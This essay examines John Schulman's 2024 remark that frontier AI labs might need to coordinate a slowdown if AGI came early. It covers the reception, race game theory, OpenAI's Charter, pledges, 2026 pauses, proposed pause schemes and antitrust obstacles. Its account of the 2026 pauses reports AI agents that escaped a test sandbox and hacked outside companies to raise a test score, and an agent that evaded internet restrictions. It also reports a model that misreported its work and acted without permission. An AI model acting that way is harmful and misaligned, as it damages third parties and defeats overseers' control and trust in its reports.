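# John Schulman's suggestion that AI labs coordinate a slowdown if AGI arrives early

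## What Schulman said, and how it was received

In May 2024 John Schulman, a cofounder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that if artificial general intelligence (AGI) came much sooner than expected, the companies training the largest AI models would probably need to agree on limits to training and deployment. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person, though definitions differ on how capable it must be. Deployment means putting a trained model into use, by customers or the company's own staff. Schulman was describing a coordinated slowdown, in which several developers limit training or deployment together. If the limited activity stops altogether, the slowdown is a pause.

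Schulman's suggestion is interesting largely because it came from inside OpenAI, one of a handful of frontier labs, which are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. He made it briefly and hedged nearly every sentence. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* (2024) runs for an hour and thirty-five minutes, and the chapter on planning for AGI takes up about twelve minutes. For the idea to work, a lab must be unwilling to slow down alone, a few labs must be able to agree and keep their word, and they must be able to use the time they gain. Schulman touched on all of this in passing, so his exact wording matters.

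Schulman cofounded OpenAI in December 2015, shortly before finishing a doctorate at UC Berkeley, and led the team that developed ChatGPT, according to Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. The team specialized in reinforcement learning, which means training a system by rewarding the behavior one wants. By May 2024 he ran post-training. Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next word or piece of a word across a huge body of text, until it can imitate almost any page on the internet. Post-training then turns the model into something like an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks in ways people find useful. Schulman was therefore in charge of making the models work well for users, while other people were then responsible for alignment in the long-term sense of getting much more capable AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend.

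### The exchange of May 2024

The question about AGI followed from Schulman's own forecasts. In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel began by asking what models would soon be able to do. Schulman expected them to carry out whole coding projects within a year or two, whereas at the time they mostly suggested individual functions. He said labs had hardly begun to train models on long tasks, so easy gains remained. Patel asked what would then separate such a model from a human colleague. Schulman mentioned taste, a feel for ambiguity, and mundane obstacles such as using software made for people, but admitted he could not say what the main remaining weaknesses would be. Patel said that OpenAI should therefore be planning for the possibility of AGI very soon, and Schulman agreed that this would be reasonable.

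Asked what the plan would be if AGI came in the next year, Schulman answered only for OpenAI. He said the company would want to be careful and might "slow down a little bit on training and deployment" until it was fairly sure it could deal with the system safely. It would need a good understanding of what the system could do and what it was going to do. His reason was that "our understanding is still rudimentary in a lot of ways."

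Patel pointed out that OpenAI was presumably careful already, since it tested models before releasing them, and asked what extra care would consist of. Schulman said it might mean not training the next, smarter model, or training it only with great caution and inside a proper sandbox (an isolated computing environment that keeps the model away from outside systems). It might also mean not deploying the existing model at scale. One company can do all of this by itself, and neither man had yet asked what other companies would be doing.

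Patel pointed out that if AGI turned out to be easier than people had thought, it would be easier for everyone, and asked what would happen when other companies reached the same level while OpenAI held back. Schulman called the game theory "a little tough to think through". He said he did not expect AGI the following year, though it could be two or three years away, before saying "You probably need some coordination." "The larger entities" doing this kind of training would all have to agree on reasonable limits to deployment or further training. Without that agreement there would be race dynamics, the pressure on each developer to move fast and accept more risk because rivals may get ahead, and staying ahead might mean compromising on safety.

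Schulman raised coordination among labs only after Patel pointed out a flaw in his first answer, which relied on caution by one company. His remark is therefore closer to an admission that one lab's caution probably would not be enough than to a policy he had come to propose.

Patel next asked what the labs would be pausing deployment *until*. Schulman replied that they could stop further training, stop deployment, or avoid "certain types of training that might be riskier", all under some set of common rules. He did not name the riskier types, but the rest of the conversation suggests he may have meant training a model on long sequences of actions with tools. He was less sure about this than about the standard method of the day, which rewards a model for messages that people approve of and which felt very safe to him. A model trained on long sequences of actions might have "some incentive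 to do a lot of wacky things" on the way to its result, and he would want labs to be careful with such training if scary capabilities began to show up.

Patel asked again what the pause would wait for, and Schulman said he had no good answer. A little later he added that he would much prefer that labs keep releasing slightly better systems and never have to lock anything down.

Schulman suggested restraint in both training and deployment, and he named both every time he described it, from his first answer to his last list of options. Summaries often mention only deployment, probably because Patel's questions kept returning to it. The omission matters because a lab that only holds back its products can keep training stronger models, and will have a bigger jump to release when the pause ends.

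Schulman and Patel did not discuss governments until about forty minutes later, when Patel raised a related problem. He asked what would happen if companies that kept people in charge of important decisions lost out to companies run entirely by AI. Schulman said you would "obviously need some kind of regulation", and that either every country would have to sign up to it or all the providers of AI models would have to impose the requirement. He granted that this would be hard. The reasoning is similar to his earlier argument, in that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage, so everyone has to be held to the same rule. For AGI itself, arguably the graver case, he had spoken only of agreement among developers. I would not read much into the difference, since he was thinking aloud both times, but the interview can't be cited as a call for government to enforce a pause.

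### What "sooner than expected" means

Schulman's suggestion applies only if AGI comes "way sooner than expected", a phrase that can mean at least three things. It could mean that AGI arrives within a short span, such as a year or two, that it arrives much earlier than its developers' own best guess, or that it arrives before anyone knows how to handle it safely.

In May 2024 nobody needed to choose. AGI in 2025 would have been early in every sense. The meanings come apart in a duller scenario, in which AGI turns up exactly when Schulman thought it would. Patel's last question was for his median estimate of when AI would replace him in his own job. "Maybe five years," Schulman said, which points to 2029. (An AI that can replace a senior AI researcher is not quite the same thing as AGI, but it is near enough to serve as his forecast here.)

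Suppose AGI arrives in 2029 and understanding is still as rudimentary as it was in 2024. The calendar and forecast readings give no special reason to slow down, since AGI would have arrived five years later rather than the next year, and the forecast would have been right. Only the readiness reading gives labs a reason to slow down, even though everything that worried Schulman would be in place, because they would have an enormously capable system without a good understanding of what it can or will do.

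The reverse case supports the same conclusion. If AGI had arrived in 2025, but after a breakthrough that let researchers see precisely what a model was doing, the labs should still have slowed down under the forecast reading. But Schulman's own formula was to go slower until they were "pretty sure" they could deal with the system safely, so they could have carried on almost at once.

His stated reason therefore favors the readiness reading, since he says an early arrival is bad because it leaves less time to learn. The forecast reading also has some merit. A lab surprised by AGI has learned that its picture of the technology was wrong, and it should probably trust its own safety judgments a little less too. But forecasts make a poor trigger because they change. In a 2022 interview, by Buteau's summary, Schulman predicted that AI might outperform people at most existing jobs within about five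 years, or around 2027. Two years later, his median estimate for the automation of his own job was again five years away. The two answers do not contradict each other, because they address different questions and his job may well be harder to automate than most. But they do show how a threshold set at "sooner than expected" moves whenever the forecaster updates.

If the condition is about readiness, however, it is harder to check than a date. Whether a lab understands its model well enough is a judgment call, and the people best placed to make it work for the lab that wants to continue. The condition also becomes much broader. A plan that sounded like a contingency for an unlikely event would apply to any AGI that arrives before safety research has caught up, which may well be the normal case.

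### The reception in 2024

The interview appeared on 15 May 2024. The same week, Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, left the company, and Schulman took over alignment. When he gave the interview, he was head of post-training and did not know he would soon take on the other role. After his appointment, people went through the hour-and-a-half interview, in which he thought aloud about AGI, for signs of whether he was up to the task. *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about the departures, has a chapter of about three and a half minutes on the interview.

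The most detailed response came on 21 May from the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024), he wrote that he was pleasantly surprised and impressed, mainly by Schulman's willingness to say that he did not know. He thought Schulman had no good plan for alignment but was far less confused about lacking one than most people in similar positions. Mowshowitz had never heard a good plan from anyone for the scenario where several labs reach AGI early and at about the same time, and he thought Schulman's speculations pointed in roughly the right direction.

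The rest of the review was much more critical. Mowshowitz thought the slowdown Schulman contemplated was radically insufficient. He suspected that people at OpenAI were using a weak definition of AGI, and that Schulman had not taken in what it would mean for an AI to do his job, even though Schulman expected that in about five years. This reading of the transcript seems right to me, because "a little bit" is an odd amount to slow down for a machine that can do the work of the people who build it. Mowshowitz also worried about how quickly Schulman had dismissed instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal may find it useful to gain power or resources. Schulman had said he found it hard to see why a model would want to take over the world in order to write an app, though he granted that an instruction like "make money" might lead to bad behavior. Mowshowitz also saw an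 assumption throughout the conversation that progress would be gradual, so that today's methods would keep working with some scaling up.

Despite these criticisms, Mowshowitz came away impressed because he was comparing Schulman with whoever else might plausibly have taken over alignment at OpenAI that week. By that standard, Schulman looked like the best available choice. Mowshowitz's praise was for Schulman's candor, and it lends the coordination idea little support beyond the point that nobody else had a better one.

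Readers who commented on LessWrong, the forum where the review also appeared, were harsher. One criticized how often Schulman said "maybe". This reader considered not training the smarter model and not deploying at scale the bare minimum, and thought Schulman seemed to be guessing at these steps when he should have been describing existing plans. Another found the interview terrifying and summarized the plan as being careful and cooperating with the other companies, ending the summary with "I guess".

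The complaint about the maybes is a bit unfair. Patel had asked what being careful would mean, and Schulman used most of the maybes to list options. He said you can make sure of sandboxing if you do go on training, though the commenter took it to be only under consideration. But the larger complaint still holds, because a cofounder of OpenAI, asked directly what the company would do if AGI came within a year, thought of some sensible options on the spot and mentioned no procedure for choosing among them.

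Many people treated the interview only as news about dates. Patel had put "plan for 2027 AGI" in the episode title, although the relevant chapter was labeled "Plan for AGI 2025" and Schulman had said only that two or three years was possible. On OpenAI's community forum, in the thread *OpenAI Cofounder John Schulman Interview*, users argued about whether 2027 was believable. One thought AGI was more than a couple of years off. Another said that startups have to make outrageous promises to get funding, and that it was the job of people at OpenAI to talk aspirationally. The thread also included a thoughtful proposal to test whether the system could take on a week-long project, such as building a marketing site, with as few check-ins as a middling skilled employee would need. The posters did not discuss what labs should do together if a system passed.

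Few named commentators responded to the coordination remark itself, and Mowshowitz's response seems to be the only one of any length. In 2024, at least, almost nobody examined whether labs could coordinate a slowdown.

### What he has said since

Schulman left his alignment job at OpenAI in August 2024 for Anthropic, another frontier lab. His departure note, as Buteau summarizes it, said he wanted to focus more deeply on alignment and return to hands-on technical work. By February 2025 he was on his way to a startup led by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, as Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. He is now chief scientist of the startup, Thinking Machines. Because he left OpenAI less than three months after the interview, it soon lost its value as evidence of the lab's future alignment policy. It has held up better as evidence of his own views, because he has since returned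 to the subject.

Coordination came up again in December 2025, when Schulman gave an interview to Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Most of the conversation covered failed early projects at OpenAI, the state of reinforcement learning, and how to manage a lab. But daily.dev's summary also lists uncertainty about when AGI will come and "the challenges of coordinating between major AI labs" as topics.

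Schulman's clearest statement dates from July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading labs asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They used "pacing" to mean deliberately setting the speed of development, which need not mean stopping it. The Decoder observed that the signatories' comments show them disagreeing with one another, so a signature alone is weak evidence of a person's views. In a comment preserved in akrolsmir's copy of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), Schulman wrote that he signed because the statement helps to make it "common knowledge" that developers may need mechanisms for coordinating with one another as automated AI research speeds up progress. He also wanted labs to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government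 got involved.

In game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. This matters in a race because the head of a lab may privately favor going slower but continue racing if they believe the others would not follow. A public list of names binds no one, but it makes that belief harder to hold. This is at least part of the game theory that Schulman had found tough to think through in 2024.

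Two other things had changed since the podcast. In 2024 the labs would presumably work out how to coordinate once AGI arrived, but in 2026 Schulman wanted them to design the mechanisms beforehand. He also described a different trigger. The need to coordinate might now come from automated AI research, meaning AI systems that do the work of improving AI, and the acceleration that could follow. He did not mention AGI arriving sooner than expected. The new condition concerns the speed of progress and does not depend on anyone's forecast. It fits well with the readiness reading of his earlier words, since faster progress is a problem mainly if understanding fails to keep up.

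Six weeks later, Schulman returned to Patel's podcast to discuss how close that acceleration was, alongside two other researchers, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) opened by asking for the most likely technical reason that superintelligent machines would *not* have transformed the world by 2036. Schulman pointed to bottlenecks. He said people still have many advantages over the models, and each new model catches up on some of them, but the work then gets stuck wherever the model is weakest, where its judgment is poor or it cannot check itself well. He described a cycle in which a new model amazes everyone, people declare that this is AGI, and after a month or so of use it starts to feel dumb. He suggested there might be more of these cycles than anyone expects.

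Schulman was not necessarily giving his own forecast, because Patel had asked him for the best case against rapid self-improvement. But part of his answer was about the present. He said that a model that writes far more code than a person "doesn't make you 100X more productive", and that for now the bottlenecks are enough to prevent explosive growth. This is consistent with his July comment, because automated research can speed up progress without causing an explosion, and the time to plan a slowdown is before one is needed. By Schulman's account, then, the development that might call for coordination was under way in September 2026 but had not gone far enough to get out of control.

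## Why one lab would not slow down alone

Schulman's case for coordination assumes that labs left to themselves will race, perhaps at the expense of safety. A lab might race because it does better that way whatever its rivals do, or because it would gladly slow down but can't count on the others to do the same. If the problem is only distrust, the lab needs reassurance that its rivals will slow down too. Reassurance won't stop a lab that gains by racing regardless, so someone else would have to.

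### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing the other's choice. The numbers below are invented and represent how good each outcome is for a lab, counting both profits and danger.

| A lab's own choice | Its rival slows | Its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 3 | 0 |
| Race, with little fear of the danger | 4 | 1 |
| Race, with great fear of the danger | 2 | 1 |

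If a lone racer gets 4, the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma. A lab that expects its rival to slow does better by racing (4 against 3), and so does a lab that expects its rival to race (1 against 0). Both labs race and get 1 each, though they could have had 3 each. Promising to slow down doesn't help by itself, since a lab that believes its rival's promise still gains by breaking its own. The promise has to be enforced, and in this example any penalty for racing worth more than 1 point would be enough, because each lab would then do better by slowing whatever its rival does.

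If the labs fear the danger so much that a lone racer gets only 2, the game becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them could leave to chase a hare. A lab still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to slow if its rival slows. If a lab thinks its rival will slow with probability p, slowing is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Slowing is the better choice when 3p > 1 + p, or when p is above one half. If the labs feared the danger even more, so that a lone racer got only 1, a lab should slow once p passed one third.

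The "common knowledge" that Schulman hoped for in July 2026 would help in the stag hunt. If a public signal raised p, the probability that the other lab slows down, from 0.4 to 0.6, it would change what both labs should do. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lab would still do better by racing even if p were 1.

The trust required rises quickly with the number of labs. If one lab that keeps racing is enough to spoil the slowdown, a lab with four rivals needs all four to slow down. If it gives each rival an independent 80 percent chance of slowing down, the chance that all four will is about 41 percent.

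In both games, labs are assumed to prefer slowing together to racing together. Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy before joining Anthropic, disagreed in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, saying he does not think everyone in AI wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race. If he is right about even one major lab, reassuring that lab that the others will slow down won't be enough, because it does not want a joint slowdown.

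### How competition erodes safety

Real labs also choose how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of that choice, in which n teams compete to build the first AI. (Carl Shulman is a different person from John Schulman.) Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

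A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues then worked out the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. When nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it had a 1/n chance of doing anyway. Gain and loss balance when s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en. Extra teams raise the risk because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety.

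Take μ = 2, so that differences in capability can be twice as large as anything a team could gain by dropping all precautions, and e = 1. The formulas then give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities increases the danger because teams can use it to tell when a risk is worth taking. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance, and when capabilities are public, the leader cuts precautions whenever the runner-up is close behind. However, if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, adding teams makes things safer, since a weak and reckless team is less likely to win. Lower enmity between teams always helps, and halving it reduces the 42 percent in the table to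 23.

Schulman's hope for common knowledge concerns what rivals are willing to do. Frontier labs already know roughly how capable their rivals are, since anyone can test a released model, but they know much less about whether those rivals would slow down.

The model makes Schulman's worry precise, because every team in it fully understands the danger and most still take too much risk. Its percentages are not forecasts, because it assumes that teams choose once, the winner takes everything, and nobody can stop and start again.

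### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

Armstrong and colleagues thought the best way to reduce the number of teams was to encourage them to merge. OpenAI promised something close to that in its 2018 Charter because it worried that late-stage AGI development would become a race without time for precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

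This commitment is unusual because a lab could carry it out without waiting for any rival to slow down. Schulman did not mention it in 2024, although Patel was asking about AGI within about a year. But in Patel's scenario, OpenAI was ahead and holding back while others caught up, so the clause would not strictly have applied until one of them was about to overtake it.

The clause's current status is unclear. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI still cited it as one of the ways it had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome. But the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 do not mention stepping aside, as Desmarais (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principles*. In them, OpenAI does envisage working with governments and other AGI projects to "sufficiently solve" serious safety problems before going further, which is closer to Schulman's suggestion than the Charter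 was. The Charter, including the clause, was still on OpenAI's website on 24 June 2026.

OpenAI has shown no public sign of coming close to using the clause. By early September its leaders were openly invoking the arrival of AGI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, yet OpenAI and Anthropic were competing as hard as ever. The clause also lets OpenAI decide whether a rival is "value-aligned", and a company preparing to sell shares to the public has a strong incentive to doubt that a rival is.

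### Pledges with a condition attached

Other lab leaders have made statements that largely fit Schulman's premise. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would favor a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought he would. Also at Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would prefer a slower pace, but that rivals abroad were building the same technology about as fast and an enforceable deal with them would be very hard to get. He said he was confident that he and Hassabis could work it out if the race were only between the two of them.

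In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on recursive self-improvement (AI systems designing and building their own successors). They wrote that the company expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. They thought one lab could pause alone immediately, but that this would accomplish much less and mostly change who was in front. If a slowdown let the least cautious developers catch up, it might leave everyone less safe.

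These statements support the premise, since a lab that was ready to slow down alone would not make its offer conditional on others slowing down too. They don't show which of the two games the labs are in. Slowing together beats racing together in both, so a lab in either game could sincerely offer to slow down if the others did. Favaro and Clark's demand for verification suggests that they take the prisoner's dilemma seriously, at least for rivals. They called the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous, because a lab that carried on while the others paused could take the lead.

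A lab that makes a conditional pledge also gives up nothing until someone meets the condition. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, says the labs did not pause because they had no confidence that others would follow. That may be right, but labs that saw no need for a pause would have acted the same way.

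### What OpenAI did alone

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI slowed down without an agreement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI had revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. One of those companies was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. There were also early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework.

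On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its sandboxes and extend its monitoring, and resumed work in stages as each part met the new security standards. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" to its research, without giving a figure. Monitoring alone was adding roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold, but smaller runs and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

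OpenAI made this announcement a few days after Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the claim that no lab will ever move first. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that after incidents of its own, it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026).

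OpenAI paused again after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions on 20 September and reached a public chatbot. The company stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that the company considered the incident less serious than the earlier ones. OpenAI abandoned that training run and planned to start a new one with more safeguards. Customers again noticed nothing. The pause lasted until 1 October, and frontier training has since run without live internet access, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

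During that pause, OpenAI also confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks unaided. But according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), it was also less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. OpenAI never released the model and moved on to later ones that it expected to be even more capable. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, "AI #195").

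### From two weeks to a long pause

So a lab will sometimes slow down alone, and the strongest form of Schulman's premise is false. A weaker form, that no lab will give up its position in the race alone, has held up well in 2026. OpenAI kept its place at the front after its first pause. It released GPT-6 Astra in early September, about two weeks after announcing the pause. Demand was so heavy that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Within days it also revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

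The pauses also brought OpenAI benefits that it did not have to share. A lab whose agents break into other companies has good selfish reasons to fix its sandboxes. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause. A lab that slows down alone gets 0 in the two-lab example, but for two weeks after a frightening accident, slowing alone may well be worth more than racing.

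That calculation changes as the pause gets longer. Favaro and Clark reported that the length of tasks AI can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that rate holds, the length of tasks a rival's AI can complete would grow by about 8 percent during a two-week pause and nearly triple during a six-month one. The pausing lab's own benefits don't grow in the same way, since most of them arrive once it has closed the hole in its sandbox. A lab might find problems that take longer to fix, and OpenAI's largest training run was still on hold after the two weeks. But short pauses after accidents are poor evidence that a lab would accept a long one for the sake of everyone else.

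OpenAI seems to have reached a similar conclusion. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Siddiqui. In a 30 November post proposing shared limits, the company said its own pause had hurt it competitively and argued that a lab holding back alone can fall behind, according to the summary in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI has an obvious interest in binding its rivals, but it had also already paused without waiting for them.

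## Whether a few labs could agree and keep to it

When Patel kept asking in 2024 what a pause would be for, Schulman replied that if labs could coordinate one, that would already be a pretty good scenario. He said that building the largest models takes a great deal of capital and has many complex parts, and that because so few organizations can do it, "it does seem possible to coordinate." He was less sure how they would sustain a pause for long.

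Schulman's argument depends on the number of capable developers staying small. Those developers must also be able to make a deal legally and to check on one another. He did not discuss either condition.

### Who would have to join

The amount of capital needed still keeps nearly everyone from competing at the frontier. In the United States, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead, and Meta and SpaceX (which owns xAI) are some way behind, so an American pact would have about five members.

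Plenty of other developers are close behind, though, many with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match closed models' scores. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of capability, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Three or four months may be too low an estimate, because developers can tune their models to well-known tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones.

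If the American labs all stopped for six months and the followers kept up their speed, Raschka's measure implies that the followers would catch up after three months and lead for the other three. If the private tests are the better guide, the American labs would still be ahead when they started again. A pact among American labs could therefore last a few months without them losing their lead, and perhaps longer, since they also have stronger unreleased models.

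The followers might slow down too, if some of their speed comes from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in the summer for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", as Willison noted. Distillation is much better for catching up with a leader than for overtaking one. But a lab that paused training and kept selling its best model would still be supplying its rivals with training material. This is another reason to limit deployment as well as training, as Schulman suggested.

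American politicians would find even a brief Chinese lead hard to accept. When Kimi K3 took first place on a coding leaderboard in July, the White House technology adviser David Sacks warned that the US might lose the race and used the result to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

A longer slowdown would have to include Chinese labs, which would be much harder to arrange. In the earlier example, the chance that all four of a lab's rivals would slow down was 41 percent. If DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were each as likely to slow down as those four, the chance that all seven would do so is 21 percent. American labs can sue one another in the same courts, but they have no similar way to hold a Chinese lab to an agreement, so the two governments would have to make the deal.

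People who want a slowdown disagree about which agreement should come first. Alex Zhao of OpenAI, in a comment preserved by akrolsmir, thought coordination among American labs was feasible and might even be straightforward, but that the arms race with China was the much larger threat. Mowshowitz reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026) that the policy analyst Samuel Hammond would solve the problem at home first and leave China for later. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, thinks an agreement would need only the US and China to begin with.

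### A scheme from 2023

The idea of a coordinated pause was already fairly well developed before Schulman's interview. In September 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, set out a scheme for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. It would run as follows:

1. Someone tests each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding security flaws or helping to develop biological weapons.
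2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The first developer contains the model, works out why it failed, tries to make it safer and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

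Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do that once a model's weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett wanted participants not to release frontier model weights at all.

A failed test is a better trigger for a pause than Schulman's "sooner than expected" because it doesn't depend on anyone's forecast. But Alaga and Schuett left open what counts as failing and which models count as similar. Those definitions would have mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and Anthropic saw no need to. Under a stricter version of the scheme, an outsider would have decided whether Anthropic's models were similar enough to OpenAI's that Anthropic had to stop too.

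Alaga and Schuett described four versions:

| Version | Why a lab pauses | Who checks | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure | Nobody formally, though staff may blow the whistle | Each lab for itself |
| Pausing agreement | A contract among the labs | The other labs | The labs together |
| Mutual auditor | Each lab's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
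| Required pausing | The law | A regulator | The regulator |

They liked the voluntary version least, because a single lab that stayed out might cause severe harm. They thought the mutual auditor came close to the best balance of usefulness and feasibility, and that governments should eventually require pausing by law.

Alaga and Schuett admitted that they had no empirical evidence for the benefits of their proposal. They doubted that labs would sign a binding agreement, and a lab that did sign could break it and pay the damages, unless the penalty was large and tied to revenue. They also warned that labs might train models to pass the tests, and that a leading lab might trigger a pause to hold its rivals back, or a trailing one to catch up. Researchers could keep improving their methods during a pause, causing capabilities to jump when it ended.

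Alaga and Schuett also thought people were too worried about China catching up, partly because US export controls made it harder for Chinese labs to get the cutting-edge chips they need to train frontier models. That is still true, though some companies have found ways around the controls. They also thought Chinese companies had less incentive to build frontier language models because they feared the Communist Party's reaction, which is hard to believe now that a Chinese company has built Kimi. Finally, they expected pauses to be too short for China to catch up meaningfully, but a lag of three or four months leaves little room for a pause.

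### The antitrust problem

Alaga and Schuett worried most that a pause might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are a standard example, since companies that restrict supply together can usually raise prices.

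In a coordinated pause, competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, concluded in *Lawfare* in June 2026 that an outright agreement to pause risks *per se* treatment under antitrust law. The most natural reading of Schulman's suggestion is a direct agreement among the larger developers, which is therefore the version with the most legal risk.

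Safety might not be a defense even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would make engineering dangerous. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because the Sherman Act reflects Congress's judgment that competition produces better results. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, where the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who aren't the labs' customers. But a lab's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

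Felstead considers the mutual auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement, although one lab's failed test would still stop another lab's product. Voluntary pausing raises little legal concern because the labs haven't agreed to anything. The commitments, duties to notify, checks and penalties that would make a pause hold also make it legally dangerous, because they would all help a plaintiff prove that the labs had an agreement.

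Labs may avoid cooperating on safety even if a court would have ruled in their favor. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, pointed out that the possibility of an antitrust case can deter them, and that Anthropic had asked regulators in 2024 to explain what they would allow. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have since opened an inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants the agencies to say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason.

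A law requiring developers to stop at certain thresholds would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution and the least likely to come soon. Hammond suggests an industry consortium with narrow antitrust exemptions, modeled on Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which protects some government-sponsored agreements between companies. The consortium would pay for independent checks and enforce coordinated delays. Felstead also favors a narrow mechanism and warns that labs could use a broad exemption as cover for ordinary collusion.

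### Checking that a lab has stopped

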